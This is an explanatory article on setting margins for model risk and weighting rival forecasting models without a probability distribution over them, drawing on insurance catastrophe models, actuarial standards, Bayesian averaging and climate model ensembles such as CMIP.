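# Setting margins for model risk and weighting a few rival models without a probability distribution over them

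## Three sources of error in a forecast

Model risk is the risk that a forecast is wrong because its model misrepresents the thing being forecast. It is hardest to handle when a forecaster has two or three models that look reasonable but give different forecasts, and the data aren't good enough to rank them. Insurers have this problem with hurricanes and climate scientists have it with warming. So do people who plan around forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. They usually keep something in reserve in case the forecast is wrong, which actuaries call a margin, and combine the models by giving each a weight.

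Severe hurricanes are too rare for insurers to estimate their cost from past claims, so insurers license catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of years of storms and apply each storm to a list of insured buildings. Dietz and Niehörster (2020) report in *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance* that the three leading commercial models' estimates of the insured loss from a 1-in-250-year Florida hurricane ranged from $54 billion to $151 billion. The figures come from *Catastrophe Model Blending*, a talk by the State Farm actuary Mao (2014), but on the original slide both ends of that range are from a single model, EQECAT's.

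| Model | Mean estimate ($bn) | 95% uncertainty interval ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| RMS | 86.3 | 65.0–110.0 |
| AIR | 93.9 | 89.9–99.8 |
| EQECAT | 100.5 | 53.9–150.9 |

The mean estimates, all for property insured in 2007, lie within about $14 billion of one another. The models differ more in how far off those estimates might be. AIR's interval is so narrow that it excludes both rivals' mean estimates. A second handout from the same seminar, the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Property Catastrophe Model Blending* (2014), shows a similar pattern for a 1-in-100-year storm. Its four models have central figures between $48 billion and $62 billion, but their upper limits range from $53 billion to $146 billion.

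Suppose an insurer pays one per cent of every Florida hurricane claim. For the 1-in-250-year storm, it needs between $0.86 billion and $1 billion based on the models' mean estimates, or $1.5 billion to cover the top of EQECAT's interval. The insurer must decide how much to hold even though, as Mao notes, the historical record is too sparse to judge which model is best.

### Means, percentiles and margins

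A probability distribution lists the possible outcomes of something uncertain, such as annual losses, with a probability for each. Its mean is the average outcome over a very long run of years with the same probabilities. Its standard deviation measures spread, roughly how far a typical year lands from the mean. A percentile is the value that outcomes stay below a given percentage of the time, so annual losses stay below their 98th percentile in 98 years out of 100.

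The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association's *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* gives all three for the association, which insures property on the Texas coast. In the RMS model, using long-run storm rates, its mean annual loss is $374 million. The standard deviation is four times that, $1.5 billion, because most years cost little and a few cost billions. The 98th percentile, which insurers call the 1-in-50-year loss, is $3.86 billion. The association warns that this phrase can mislead, since it means a 2% chance of a loss at least that large in any given year, not that such losses come 50 years apart. Likewise, a 1-in-250-year loss is the 99.6th percentile.

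A margin is an amount added to a central estimate, or time or capacity held in reserve, to cover error. If the Texas association took $374 million as its central estimate and held $3.86 billion, its margin would be about $3.5 billion.

The meaning of a margin depends on the estimate it is added to. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 43* (2007), which guides US actuaries in estimating an insurer's unpaid claims, requires them to identify the measure they use, such as a mean, a percentile, or a central estimate plus a risk margin. The term "best estimate" is not precise enough. The standard's "actuarial central estimate" is an expected value over "reasonably possible outcomes" only, so it may leave out extreme events whose contribution nobody can estimate reliably; the drafters had in mind events like "the next asbestos".

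### Process, parameter and model risk

The same standard lists three sources of uncertainty in an estimate, which a small invented forecast can illustrate. An insurer covers 10,000 electric bicycles against theft and pays $2,000 for each one stolen. Its records cover 2,000 policy-years (one bicycle covered for one year) and include 100 thefts, so it estimates the chance of theft at 5% a year and expects 500 thefts and $1 million in claims.

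**Process risk** is the chance variation in outcomes that remains even if the model and its parameters are exactly right. If the true theft rate is exactly 5%, the number of thefts will still vary from year to year, with a standard deviation of about 22 thefts, or $44,000. *Incorporating Model Error into the Actuary's Estimate of Uncertainty* (2015), a paper in the Casualty Actuarial Society's *E-Forum*, compares this to flipping a fair coin, where knowing the odds does not tell anyone how the next flip will land. To have enough money in 99 years out of 100, the insurer needs about $1.1 million, which includes a margin of $100,000.

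**Parameter risk** is the error from estimating a model's parameters on limited data, assuming the model's form is right. Here the parameter is the 5% theft rate, estimated from 100 thefts in 2,000 policy-years. A true rate of 4.5% or 5.5% could easily have produced the same count. The standard deviation of the estimate is about half a percentage point, or a tenth of the estimate itself. The insurer needs about $1.25 million to allow for both this error and chance.

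Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992, exposed a mistake of this sort. Dietz and Niehörster attribute the insurer failures that followed mainly to reliance on loss data from the previous two decades, which averaged 1.5 intense Atlantic hurricanes a year, compared with 2.2 over the longer period from 1944. Insured values were also changing, which is a slightly different problem because the old data no longer matched current conditions. The Actuarial Standards Board counts this as parameter risk too, which it defines as the risk that parameters "are not representative of future outcomes". The narrower sense, estimation error alone, is more convenient for setting margins because statisticians have formulas for it.

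In the bicycle example, **model risk** comes from assuming that the theft rate is constant (model A). A colleague proposes model B, in which the rate climbs each year. Model B fits the old records about as well and predicts a rate of 6.5% next year, or 650 thefts costing $1.3 million. If B is right, the $1.25 million reserve does not cover even an average year, although the insurer calculated it correctly and allowed for the other two risks.

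Actuaries have long known about the gap. Andrew Cairns of Heriot-Watt University set out the same three sources in a short paper, *Uncertainty in the Modelling Process* (1995). He observed that insurers routinely assessed only the variation within a model and commonly ignored the alternatives once they had selected one. He repeated the point in a fuller treatment, *A discussion of parameter and model uncertainty in insurance* (2000). At a British insurance convention, Walker warned in *Workshop on Stochastic Error, Parameter Error & Model Error* (1996) that true uncertainty greatly exceeds what random chance alone produces. In 2015 the standard methods for unpaid claims still took one model as given and measured only process and parameter risk, according to *Incorporating Model Error into the Actuary's Estimate of Uncertainty*.

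The 2007 definitions remain in force, though the Actuarial Standards Board's *ASB 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that the board has approved a proposal to revise the standard and is forming a task force. Under the current rules, an actuary may measure uncertainty but doesn't have to. An actuary who relies on a single method for any material part of an estimate should explain why.

### What pooling removes

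Insurance works because chance variation shrinks, relative to the total, as an insurer sells more policies. Venter and Sahasrabuddhe (2015), in *A Note on Parameter Risk*, give the algebra. Let N be the number of claims, X the cost of one claim and L the total cost. E(N) is the mean of N, and CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If claims are independent of one another, then

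CV(L)² = (CV(X)² + VM) / E(N)

where VM is the variance of the number of claims (the square of its standard deviation) divided by its mean. The top of the fraction stays put as the business grows, while the bottom rises with every policy sold. A hundred times as many policies therefore means a tenth of the relative spread.

Now multiply the total by an uncertain factor J, with a mean of 1, that hits every policy alike. An error in the assumed theft rate behaves this way. The new total, K, has

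CV(K)² = CV(L)² + CV(J)² + CV(L)² × CV(J)²

However small CV(L) becomes, CV(K) cannot fall below CV(J). The bicycle insurer, with its 10% error in the theft rate, runs into that floor quickly:

| Policies | Expected bill | Spread from process risk alone | Spread with parameter risk added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10,000 | 44% | 45% |
| 10,000 | $1 million | 4.4% | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | $100 million | 0.4% | 10% |

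Parameter risk is a negligible part of an insurer's total risk at a hundred policies but nearly all of it at a million, where an insurer that measured only process risk would think its business almost perfectly safe. Venter and Sahasrabuddhe tell an old fable about a trader who buys eggs at 10 cents each, sells them at a dollar a dozen, and plans to make up the difference on volume. They also reject the common fix of widening the assumed distributions of claim numbers and sizes, because this only adds process risk, which averages out as policies are added. Selling more policies provides data for later estimates but doesn't reduce the error in today's price.

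Model risk behaves the same way. If model B is right, an insurer pays $30 more per bicycle than it expected, which comes to $300,000 for 10,000 bicycles and $30 million for a million. Venter and Sahasrabuddhe class the choice of a wrong model as "specification error". They think it may outweigh every other source of risk, but their paper does not cover it.

Even for process risk, pooling depends on losses being independent, as the first formula assumes. Bicycle thefts in different towns are nearly independent, but losses on houses along one stretch of coast are not, because a single hurricane damages them together. Reiss (2018), writing for the modelling firm AIR, gives this correlation as one reason insurers add an extra charge for catastrophe risk. Uncertainty about the loss probability links policies more subtly. If every policy shares the same unknown probability, evidence that one is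 riskier than expected applies to all of them. Dietz and Niehörster cite a 1994 result by Berger and Kunreuther that a risk-averse insurer in this position must charge more per policy as it takes on more identical policies, the reverse of what pooling should achieve.

### How large a margin, and how much weight

Anyone in the Florida insurer's position must decide how large a margin to hold and how much weight to give each model. The Texas association faced both decisions for the 2026 storm season. State law settles the first by requiring the association to have funding for at least its 1-in-50-year loss. Insurance Journal's *TWIA Committee Recommends Method for Determining PML for 2026 Storm Season* (2025) describes the formula a committee proposed for the second. It gives the highest and lowest of four models a weight of 20% each and the middle two 30% each, then adds 15% to the total for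 the expense of handling claims.

The four models estimate the 1-in-50-year loss at $3.24 billion, $3.35 billion, $3.86 billion and $4.65 billion. The formula combines these into $3.74 billion, or $4.3 billion with expenses. The board adopted the $4.3 billion figure, according to Insurance Journal's *TWIA Board Sets $4.3B as 1-in-50 Probable Maximum Loss for 2026 Storm* (2026). Full weight on the lowest model would have given $3.7 billion with expenses, and full weight on the highest $5.4 billion. Until the legislature relaxed the rule in 2025, the law required funding for the 1-in-100-year loss, which would have been about $7.1 billion under the same weights. So a strict percentile can be combined with lenient weights, or a lenient percentile with strict weights, and a reader can't tell which from the final figure alone.

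The choice of central estimate can also contradict the choice of spread. *Incorporating Model Error into the Actuary's Estimate of Uncertainty* describes an actuary who averages models A and B for the central estimate but takes the spread from model B alone. The resulting distribution gives A's answer almost no probability, even though the actuary gave A half the weight in the average. Shifting the distribution to centre on the average does not fix this when the models' answers are far apart.

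Even a small weight on the rival model greatly changes the margin the bicycle insurer needs. If we treat the weight as the probability that a model is right and give model B just 10%, the $1.25 million reserve fails about one year in fourteen instead of the intended one in a hundred. This assumes that B's forecast has the same proportional error as A's. Restoring the intended failure rate takes a reserve of about $1.48 million, which nearly doubles the margin.

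The choice of weights also makes a larger dollar difference when the margin has to cover rarer events. The highest and lowest Texas models differ by $1.4 billion on the 1-in-50-year loss and by $8 billion on the 1-in-1,000-year loss. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, a state reinsurance fund that now combines six models, warns in its *2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* (2026) that a shift in the weights may have an amplified effect on estimates of losses larger than those it covers.

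## Why process and parameter margins can be calibrated and model margins cannot

Calibrating a margin objectively means setting it so that it fails at a stated rate that somebody can prove or check without a personal judgement of probability. For example, Solvency II, a European insurance law, requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive the coming year with a probability of 99.5%, so its margin may fail in one year out of 200.

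If process risk were the only risk, an insurer could look up the margin it needs. Suppose annual losses follow a normal distribution and the insurer knows the true mean and standard deviation. Losses then exceed the mean by more than 2.58 standard deviations in 0.5% of years, so holding a margin of 2.58 standard deviations is enough in the other 99.5%.

### Ten observations

Real insurers have to estimate the mean and standard deviation from past losses. Blanco and Weng's *Practical aspects of modelling parameter uncertainty for risk capital calculation* gives an example with ten losses, ranging from 94 to 125, drawn from a normal distribution. Their average is 105.7 and their sample standard deviation is 8.57. An insurer that treats both estimates as exact adds a margin of 2.58 × 8.57, or 22.1, to the average and holds 127.8.

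That margin fails about 1.8% of the time, more than three times the permitted rate. Blanco and Weng divide by ten instead of nine when computing the standard deviation, which makes it slightly smaller, and they get a failure rate of 2.2%, or about one failure every 45 years.

The insurer has made two errors. The average of ten losses differs from the true mean, which widens the likely gap between the estimate and next year's loss. The sample standard deviation is also sometimes too small, and the margin shrinks with it. Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with fatter tails, corrects for both. Let Y be next year's loss, x̄ the average of n past losses and s their sample standard deviation. The ratio

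T = (Y − x̄) / (s × √(1 + 1/n))

follows a t-distribution with n − 1 "degrees of freedom", the number that sets how fat the tails are. The true mean cancels because Y and x̄ both contain it. The true standard deviation cancels because it stretches the top and bottom of the fraction equally. So the insurer knows how T behaves without knowing either number.

With nine degrees of freedom, T stays below 3.25 in 99.5% of cases. The margin is therefore 3.25 × √1.1 = 3.41 sample standard deviations, or 29.2 in the example, and the insurer holds 134.9. This margin fails exactly 0.5% of the time, whatever the true mean and variance. The correction shrinks as data accumulate:

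| Past losses | Failure rate of a margin of 2.58 sample standard deviations | Multiple that fails exactly 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8% | 3.41 |
| 20 | 1.1% | 2.93 |
| 50 | 0.7% | 2.71 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 2.64 |

The failure rate is exactly 0.5% only as an average over many data sets. Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010), in *Failure probability under parameter uncertainty*, describe this as a regulator's view. Among a large number of independent insurers using the formula, some have had ten calm years and hold too little, others hold too much, and 0.5% fail overall. The formula gives a weaker guarantee to a single insurer looking at its own ten losses. To be 99.5% confident that it has covered the true 99.5th percentile, that insurer needs a larger margin, because it is guarding against an extreme estimation error and an extreme year at once. Frankland, Eshun and colleagues (2013), in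 *Difficult Risks and Capital Models*, a discussion paper for British actuaries, note that even statutory rules don't always make clear which definition applies.

### How far the exact result extends

Gerrard and Tsanakas prove that the true parameters drop out for every location-scale family, which is a set of distributions with the same shape that differ only in position and spread. The proof also covers any family that takes this form after an increasing transformation, such as a logarithm. The result therefore holds for the lognormal, the Weibull and some versions of the Pareto, which are all common in insurance, and heavy tails do not invalidate it.

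Exponential losses, where small losses are common and large ones steadily rarer, give a simple formula. If an insurer estimates the mean from n losses and takes the 99.5th percentile at face value, its failure rate is

[1 + (1/n) × ln 200]^(−n)

For ten losses, the rate is 1.4% when the uncorrected insurer holds 5.3 times its average loss. Holding 7.0 times the average brings the rate to exactly 0.5%.

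Gerrard and Tsanakas offer two ways to make the correction. A regulator can demand a higher nominal percentile, which for ten exponential losses means the 99.91st. Alternatively, the insurer can use Bayesian statistics. The insurer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the unknown parameters before seeing the data, then updates it on past losses and averages its forecasts over the parameter values that remain plausible. With a prior proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the unknown standard deviation, the margin fails at exactly the intended rate whatever the true parameter values are. The proof of this failure rate justifies using the prior, so nobody has to believe it.

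Fröhlich and Weng (2015), in *Modelling parameter uncertainty for risk capital calculation*, reach the same target without a prior. Their "inversion method" simulates the random variation in the past data many times. For each simulation, it works back to the parameters that would have produced the insurer's actual estimates. The forecast then incorporates the spread of those parameters.

Outside these families the guarantee weakens. For gamma-distributed losses, Blanco and Weng could show only by simulation that the inversion method comes close to the target. *Parameter uncertainty and reserve risk under Solvency II* (2016) likewise reports a good approximation for the risk that reserves for past claims prove too small. It also shows that bootstrapping, a popular technique that re-estimates the parameters from resampled data, misses the target even in a simple normal model. According to the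 paper, such methods measure how the estimate would vary between data sets, whereas the insurer has one fixed estimate and is uncertain about the true parameters. *On predictive probability matching priors* (Sweeting, 2008) finds that the prior needed to match Bayesian and long-run failure rates approximately may depend on the percentile wanted.

The problem is bigger when the thickness of the tail is unknown. *Probability-Matching Predictors for Extreme Extremes* (2013) constructs a margin for the generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme losses whose third parameter controls the tail's thickness. The probability match is exact only in the limits of an infinitely heavy tail and an extremely short one.

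Exactness can also be expensive. In one of Blanco and Weng's examples, ten losses from a two-parameter Pareto distribution imply a requirement of 827 if the insurer ignores parameter risk and more than 2,100 if it allows for it. With ten more losses the figures are 590 and 838.

All these results assume that the insurer knows the family of distributions and that past losses are relevant to next year. Gerrard and Tsanakas accept that their failure rates "may form a best-case scenario" because they leave out model risk.

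### What changes when the model is unknown

The t-distribution works because every possible true distribution has the same shape, so the cancellation fails when the shape is uncertain. Frankland and colleagues compare several distributions that look alike when fitted to the same data. Their formulas show that the problem remains even when an insurer knows the mean and standard deviation exactly. The logistic distribution and the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom are symmetrical with fat tails, while the Gumbel is skewed towards large losses.

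| True shape | Failure rate of a margin of 2.58 standard deviations | Multiple needed for a 0.5% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.5% | 2.58 |
| Logistic | 0.9% | 2.92 |
| Student-t, four degrees of freedom | 1.1% | 3.26 |
| Gumbel | 2.0% | 3.68 |

Better estimates of the mean and standard deviation don't help here, since the insurer already has them exactly.

The insurer could hold 3.68 standard deviations and cover all four shapes, but that margin would be a bound rather than a calibrated one. If losses are normal, it fails only about once in 8,600 years, and the insurer holds much more money than it needs. Frankland and colleagues say that across a broad family of models, coverage of "at least" 99.5% is generally the best one can hope for. Even that coverage is guaranteed only for the models on the list.

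The list of alternatives has no natural end. Bignozzi and Tsanakas (2016), in *Model uncertainty in risk capital measurement*, consider the widest case, in which the insurer knows the mean and standard deviation but admits every distribution that has them. Cantelli's inequality then gives a margin of √(0.995/0.005), or 14.1 standard deviations. An insurer can justify almost any multiple from 2.58 to 14.1 by choosing which alternatives to admit.

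Model risk can sometimes be turned into parameter risk by fitting a larger family of distributions. Bignozzi and Tsanakas point out that the boundary between the two risks is partly arbitrary. An actuary who uses a normal distribution when losses follow a t-distribution has picked the wrong family, but has also picked the wrong number of degrees of freedom within the larger t family. Fitting the larger family helps if it contains the true distribution. But it adds an unknown shape parameter, so the exact results no longer apply, and there are always distributions outside the larger family.

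Model risk also lacks a population to sample from. The ten past losses came from the same distribution as next year's loss, so we can use probability theory to calculate how often a sample of ten is misleading. We cannot do this for the RMS, AIR and EQECAT hurricane models, because they were not drawn from a population in which a known fraction of models is right. A long record of errors made in similar conditions can sometimes substitute for such a population, but no such record exists for 1-in-200-year events.

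Bignozzi and Tsanakas try to measure the cost of estimation error in money, but their measure depends on the unknown true distribution. They can remove this dependence when only the parameters are unknown, but not when the model is also unknown, so they calculate the measure under a range of plausible distributions instead. Gerrard and Tsanakas suggest treating the choice of model as random, because a fixed selection rule would have picked another model from another sample. This would account for bad luck in the selection, but turning it into a failure rate still requires specifying the distribution the samples come from.

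This matters because models that fit the same data often give different margins. Most of the data lie in the middle of the distribution, but the margin depends on the tail. Frankland and colleagues fitted several distributions to one long record of UK share prices. A lognormal fit made a 35% fall rarer than 1 in 200, while the Pearson Type IV, another standard family, put the 1-in-200 fall at 75%. For Denmark, which also has a long record, the most and least pessimistic models were different, so an actuary can't simply learn which model is the cautious one.

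Currie, Richards and Ritchie compared seven models of how long people will live. Each model forecasts the value, a year ahead, of a pension paid to a 70-year-old man. A value of 12.5 times the annual payment is below the average forecast of two of the models and above the 99.5th percentile of two others. An insurer that holds this amount would fall short of the expected cost under the first two models but cover more than a 1-in-200 shock under the other two.

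### How little testing can settle

Statistical tests have little power to narrow the list of models when samples are small. Frankland and colleagues simulated 20 observations at a time, fitted each distribution, and applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data. The test rejects a correct model 5% of the time by design. It rejected a normal model only 20% of the time when the data came from a Gumbel distribution, and 17% when they came from a fat-tailed t-distribution. When the data came from a normal distribution, it rejected a logistic model 3.7% of the time, less often than it rejected the normal model. Even with 200 or more observations, the test often failed to reject any of their distributions.

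An insurer can also count how often its margin fails, without estimating the shape of the distribution. Suppose a margin intended to fail in 0.5% of years has held for 200 years. The probability of that record is 0.995^200, or 37%, if the true failure rate is 0.5% a year, and 0.99^200, or 13%, if it is 1%. The record therefore favours the intended rate over double that rate by only 2.7 to 1, so someone who began with even odds between the two would end up 73% sure of the intended rate.

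A margin that works as intended fails once in 200 years on average, a rate of 0.5% a year. Ten years without a breach, the length of record in the earlier example, favour that rate over a 1% rate by only 1.05 to 1. A 200-year record with one breach favours it by only 1.4 to 1. Odds of 20 to 1 would take nearly 600 years without a breach, and even a correct margin has only a 5% chance of lasting that long without one.

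A large breach is much more informative. At the end of 2007, the bank and insurer Fortis put its 1-in-3,333-year loss at €17.6 billion, and in 2008 it lost €28 billion. Frankland and colleagues extend the stated figure with a normal distribution and calculate that a loss this large should occur once in 40 million years. Extraordinary bad luck is possible in theory, but a faulty model is a far better explanation, and Fortis found this out only by losing the money.

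### The Bayesian reply

Bayesian statisticians dispute that model risk lies outside probability. They treat a probability as a degree of belief, and a person can have a degree of belief about a hurricane model as well as about a theft rate. David Draper made this case to statisticians in 1995, and Cairns brought it to actuaries in *A discussion of parameter and model uncertainty in insurance*, which presents a method for assessing process, parameter and model risk together.

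In the procedure Bignozzi and Tsanakas describe, the forecaster lists K candidate models and gives each a prior probability, perhaps 1/K if there is no reason to favor any of them. The forecaster uses Bayes' theorem to revise these probabilities as data arrive. The forecaster can then average the models' predictions into one distribution, with one 99.5th percentile.

This reply is serious because an insurer that uses model A alone has in effect given model B a probability of zero, which is harder to defend than 10%. The Bayesian can also point out that one of the exact solutions for parameter risk used a prior, and ask why using another would be wrong.

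The trouble is that nobody can prove the same thing about the result. The 1/σ prior produces a margin that fails 0.5% of the time for every true mean and standard deviation. A prior over models does not. Suppose the mean and standard deviation are known, the only candidates are the normal and the Gumbel, and the data can't tell them apart. The insurer sets its margin at the 99.5th percentile of the averaged distribution:

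| Prior probability of the Gumbel | Margin (standard deviations) | Failure rate if normal is true | Failure rate if Gumbel is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.69 | 0.36% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 3.19 | 0.07% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 3.60 | 0.02% | 0.6% |

The failure rate in every row averages 0.5%, provided the prior probabilities are correct. The insurer's actual failure rate is in one of the last two columns and is never 0.5%. Two insurers with the same data but different priors hold different margins, and 200 years of experience may not show which insurer was right.

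The prior therefore makes the difficulty visible but does not remove it. This has some value, since colleagues can dispute the 10% an actuary writes down. But the stated 0.5% now expresses a belief, whereas the t-distribution gave a provable rate. Frankland and colleagues list simulating from a mixture of models as one way to proceed, and similarly note that the prior weights still have to come from expert judgement.

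### Closed and open sets

A set of candidate models is closed if it contains the true model and open if it does not. In a closed set, as long as the true model's prior probability was above zero, its probability approaches 100% as data accumulate, so the data can eventually overrule the prior.

Bignozzi and Tsanakas tested how quickly the probability of the true model rises as data accumulate. They gave equal prior probabilities to three distributions (gamma, lognormal and inverse gamma) and simulated losses from a known distribution. When the losses were lognormal, the average posterior probability of the lognormal model was 33.4% after ten observations and 40.6% after 140. With annual data, that gain of about seven percentage points would take 130 years.

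The capital figures were better than this suggests. When the true model was among the candidates and the insurer used whichever model had the highest probability, its capital for a 99% survival rate needed a correction of about 1% or less. But the test was easy, because the simulation fixed the shapes of the lognormal and inverse gamma candidates at their correct values. The two distributions' true capital requirements also differ by less than 3%, so confusing them changes the capital little.

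The same simulation also covered an open set, in which the losses came from a Weibull distribution that was not among the candidates. After 140 observations, the method gave the gamma a probability of 98.5%. The capital figure was 7.6% above the true requirement with ten observations and 8.9% above it with 150, so the extra data made it slightly worse. The error was on the safe side because the Weibull had a lighter tail than the gamma. If the true tail is heavier than any candidate's, the insurer can become equally confident in a model that leaves it short of capital.

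Sets of hurricane models or economic forecasts are open in practice, because every candidate simplifies what it represents. The probability that any one of them is exactly true is therefore zero, so a 30% weight on a model has to mean something else, such as the chance that it will come closest. A forecaster can set aside some probability for "none of these", but that entry has no loss distribution, and so no percentile to set the margin from. Someone must first describe what losses would look like if all the candidates were wrong, and that description is another candidate model.

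## Choosing which models to compare

Choosing the candidate models is a weighting decision, because every model left out gets a weight of zero. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, note that selection can be seen as an extreme form of weighting. Zero is the only weight that data can't correct, because Bayes' theorem updates weights by multiplying them. But including every model is no safer, since a long enough list can justify almost any margin.

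In climate science, for example, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) collects simulations from modelling centres around the world, which all run the same experiments. It accepts any model whose builders follow its guidelines, so researchers call the result an "ensemble of opportunity". Which models it includes depends partly on which centres had the staff and computers to take part. Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread (ClimSIPS v1.0.1)*, point out that such an ensemble is not a representative sample of the plausible ways to model the climate.

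Researchers usually weight these models equally. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) write in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence* that equal weighting assumes the models are reasonably independent, equally plausible and scattered around the truth, and that their range matches the real uncertainty. They add that, strictly speaking, none of these conditions holds.

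### Tests for admission

Which model is best depends on its purpose, so Knutti and colleagues ask which models are adequate for predicting a particular quantity. They take this idea from the philosopher Wendy Parker.

A candidate model should at least fit the known facts about the quantity being forecast. Some climate models simulate almost no Arctic sea ice today, and others simulate more ice in 2100 than there is now. Neither kind is useful for forecasting when the ice will disappear.

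A model's fit to past data is more useful for excluding poor models than for choosing the best one. *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that a climate model's performance on the past correlates only weakly with how much change it projects, and a proposal to remove only the severely unrealistic models. A good fit may just reflect tuning, because modellers adjust uncertain parameters until the output matches observations and then often test the model on the same observations.

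A candidate model also needs a stated mechanism, because a model can look accurate when its errors offset each other. Katzenberger and colleagues describe climate models in which errors in cloud cover and in the water content of clouds do this, so the clouds' overall effect on radiation looks more accurate than it should. Checking the parts of a model separately exposes such errors. A researcher interested in rainfall, for example, can check whether the model also gets the winds right.

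The bicycle insurer's model B (a theft rate that climbs each year) fits the old records about as well as model A (a constant rate), but so far it is only a trend fitted to a few data points. If the colleague who proposed it thinks thieves have started using cordless grinders, the insurer can test that explanation by looking for cut locks in its claims files and checking whether thefts rose sooner in cities where grinders appeared earlier.

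The model must also be relevant to the quantity being estimated. Model A could be adequate for next year's average bill but useless for the 99th percentile, which may depend on whether a gang empties a warehouse. Knutti and colleagues expect different models to do well on different quantities. They would mark a model down for every purpose only if it had a basic fault, such as a serious failure to conserve energy or water.

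Finally, it helps to ask whether anyone would act on the model, such as an underwriter who would set prices by it. This keeps out models built only to stretch the range or to make another model look moderate. CMIP has a weak version of this test, because each centre submits its own best guess. But people also defend models that suit them, and a model can be right without supporters. If an alarming model has no defender, the forecaster should find out whether people object to its mechanism or just dislike its results.

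None of these tests has a natural pass mark, so the forecaster should record which models they rejected and why. Katzenberger and colleagues ask researchers to report the performance of all available models before they rank or weight any of them.

### Near-duplicates

Model A gives the bicycle insurer an expected bill of $1 million and model B gives $1.3 million, so weighting them equally gives $1.15 million. Suppose someone adds a third model, which is model A with a few doubtful claims removed. Under equal weights, the constant-rate view now gets two thirds of the total, and the expected bill drops to about $1.1 million even though no one has learned anything about bicycle theft. Adding a near-copy of model B instead would have raised the bill to $1.2 million, also without new information.

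The simplest remedy is to give each distinct view a weight and then divide that weight among its versions. Knutti and colleagues do this with a formula that also works for partial copies. The weight of model i is proportional to

exp(−Dᵢ² / σ_D²) / (1 + Σ exp(−Sᵢⱼ² / σ_S²))

where the sum runs over every other model j. Dᵢ is the model's distance from observations, so the top of the fraction rewards performance. Sᵢⱼ is the distance between the outputs of models i and j, and σ_D and σ_S are constants the forecaster chooses. A model with no close relatives has a denominator of about 1. Two identical models have S = 0, which makes the denominator 2 and halves the weight of each.

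If all three bicycle models perform equally well and two are exact copies, the copies get a quarter of the weight each and the third model gets half. If the two similar models are a distance σ_S apart, they get 59% between them, compared with the two thirds they would get if all three models were weighted equally.

Removing the double counting doesn't tell the forecaster how much the average gains from having several models. Suppose k models have errors of the same typical size, with standard deviation σ, and the errors of every pair have correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is then σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k. For n independent models it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

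n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Three models whose errors correlate at 0.8 count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 1.15, independent models. Averaging them reduces the typical error by 7%, compared with 42% for three independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.8, or 1.25.

| Correlation between errors | 3 models | 10 models | 24 models | Upper limit |
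|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 24 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

Estimating ρ requires a record of the models' errors, because ρ is the correlation between them. Nobody has such a record for 1-in-250-year hurricanes, so a forecaster has to guess ρ from what the models have in common.

### Climate models with shared code

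Climate scientists can at least measure how well their models reproduce today's climate. *On the Number of Effective Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2010) compared 24 models with observations from 1979 to 1999 on 35 quantities, including rainfall and cloudiness. The models tended to be wrong in the same places. For most quantities, the average correlation between two models' error maps was between 0.2 and 0.6. By the formula above, averaging 24 such models is equivalent to averaging between 1.6 and 4.3 independent ones.

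Pennell and Reichler use a different count, based on the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. When all pairs are equally correlated, their formula is the same as the one above but with ρ² in place of ρ, so it gives somewhat higher numbers. By their count, the 24 models amount to between three and four. If they first remove the error pattern that the models share, the count rises to about 7.5, or 9 by another method. The lower count is the one to use for a margin, because a shared error could make every model fall short together.

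Even with the common pattern removed, nine pairs of models still had clearly correlated errors, and the models in each pair came from the same centre or shared code. Kuma and colleagues traced the code ancestry of 167 models and found 14 families. Three of these families supplied about 70% of the model runs in CMIP6, the project's sixth phase, up from about half in the third. Families grow partly because their code is easy to get. The largest descends from a US model with public source code, and models with private code have few descendants.

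Merrifield and colleagues grouped models into families by their output, using maps of temperature and air pressure averaged over 101 years. They then looked at climate sensitivity, the warming a model projects from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and gave equal weight to each family rather than to each model.

| | CMIP5 | CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations | 75 | 218 |
| Separately named models | 29 | 37 |
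| Distinct groups | 20 | 19 |
| Fall in median sensitivity with one vote per family | 0.11 °C | 0.43 °C |

CMIP6 has almost three times as many simulations as CMIP5 but one fewer distinct group. Correcting for duplicates lowers its median climate sensitivity to 3.44 °C, because the model families with high sensitivity had more versions in the set. The 95th percentile stays at about 5.4 °C, because two models without close relatives are both above 5 °C. In a small set, though, including one more model can change a high percentile a lot.

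Kuma and colleagues got a similar result from the models' code. When they divided the weight along the branches of the family tree, the gap in average sensitivity between CMIP5 and CMIP6 shrank from 0.47 °C to 0.06 °C. This suggests that much of the apparent increase came from which models people had copied, though it doesn't prove that the lower figure is right. Giving each institution equal weight worked less well and slightly widened the gap between the two phases in the feedbacks that drive warming.

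Shared code and similar output are both imperfect guides to dependence between models. Two Japanese models share an atmospheric component, yet their output differs more than that of most unrelated pairs. Models from two French centres behave alike without sharing an atmospheric component, perhaps because the centres collaborate or their ocean models are similar. Merrifield and colleagues also had to choose a cut-off for what counts as a family of models, a choice they call subjective.

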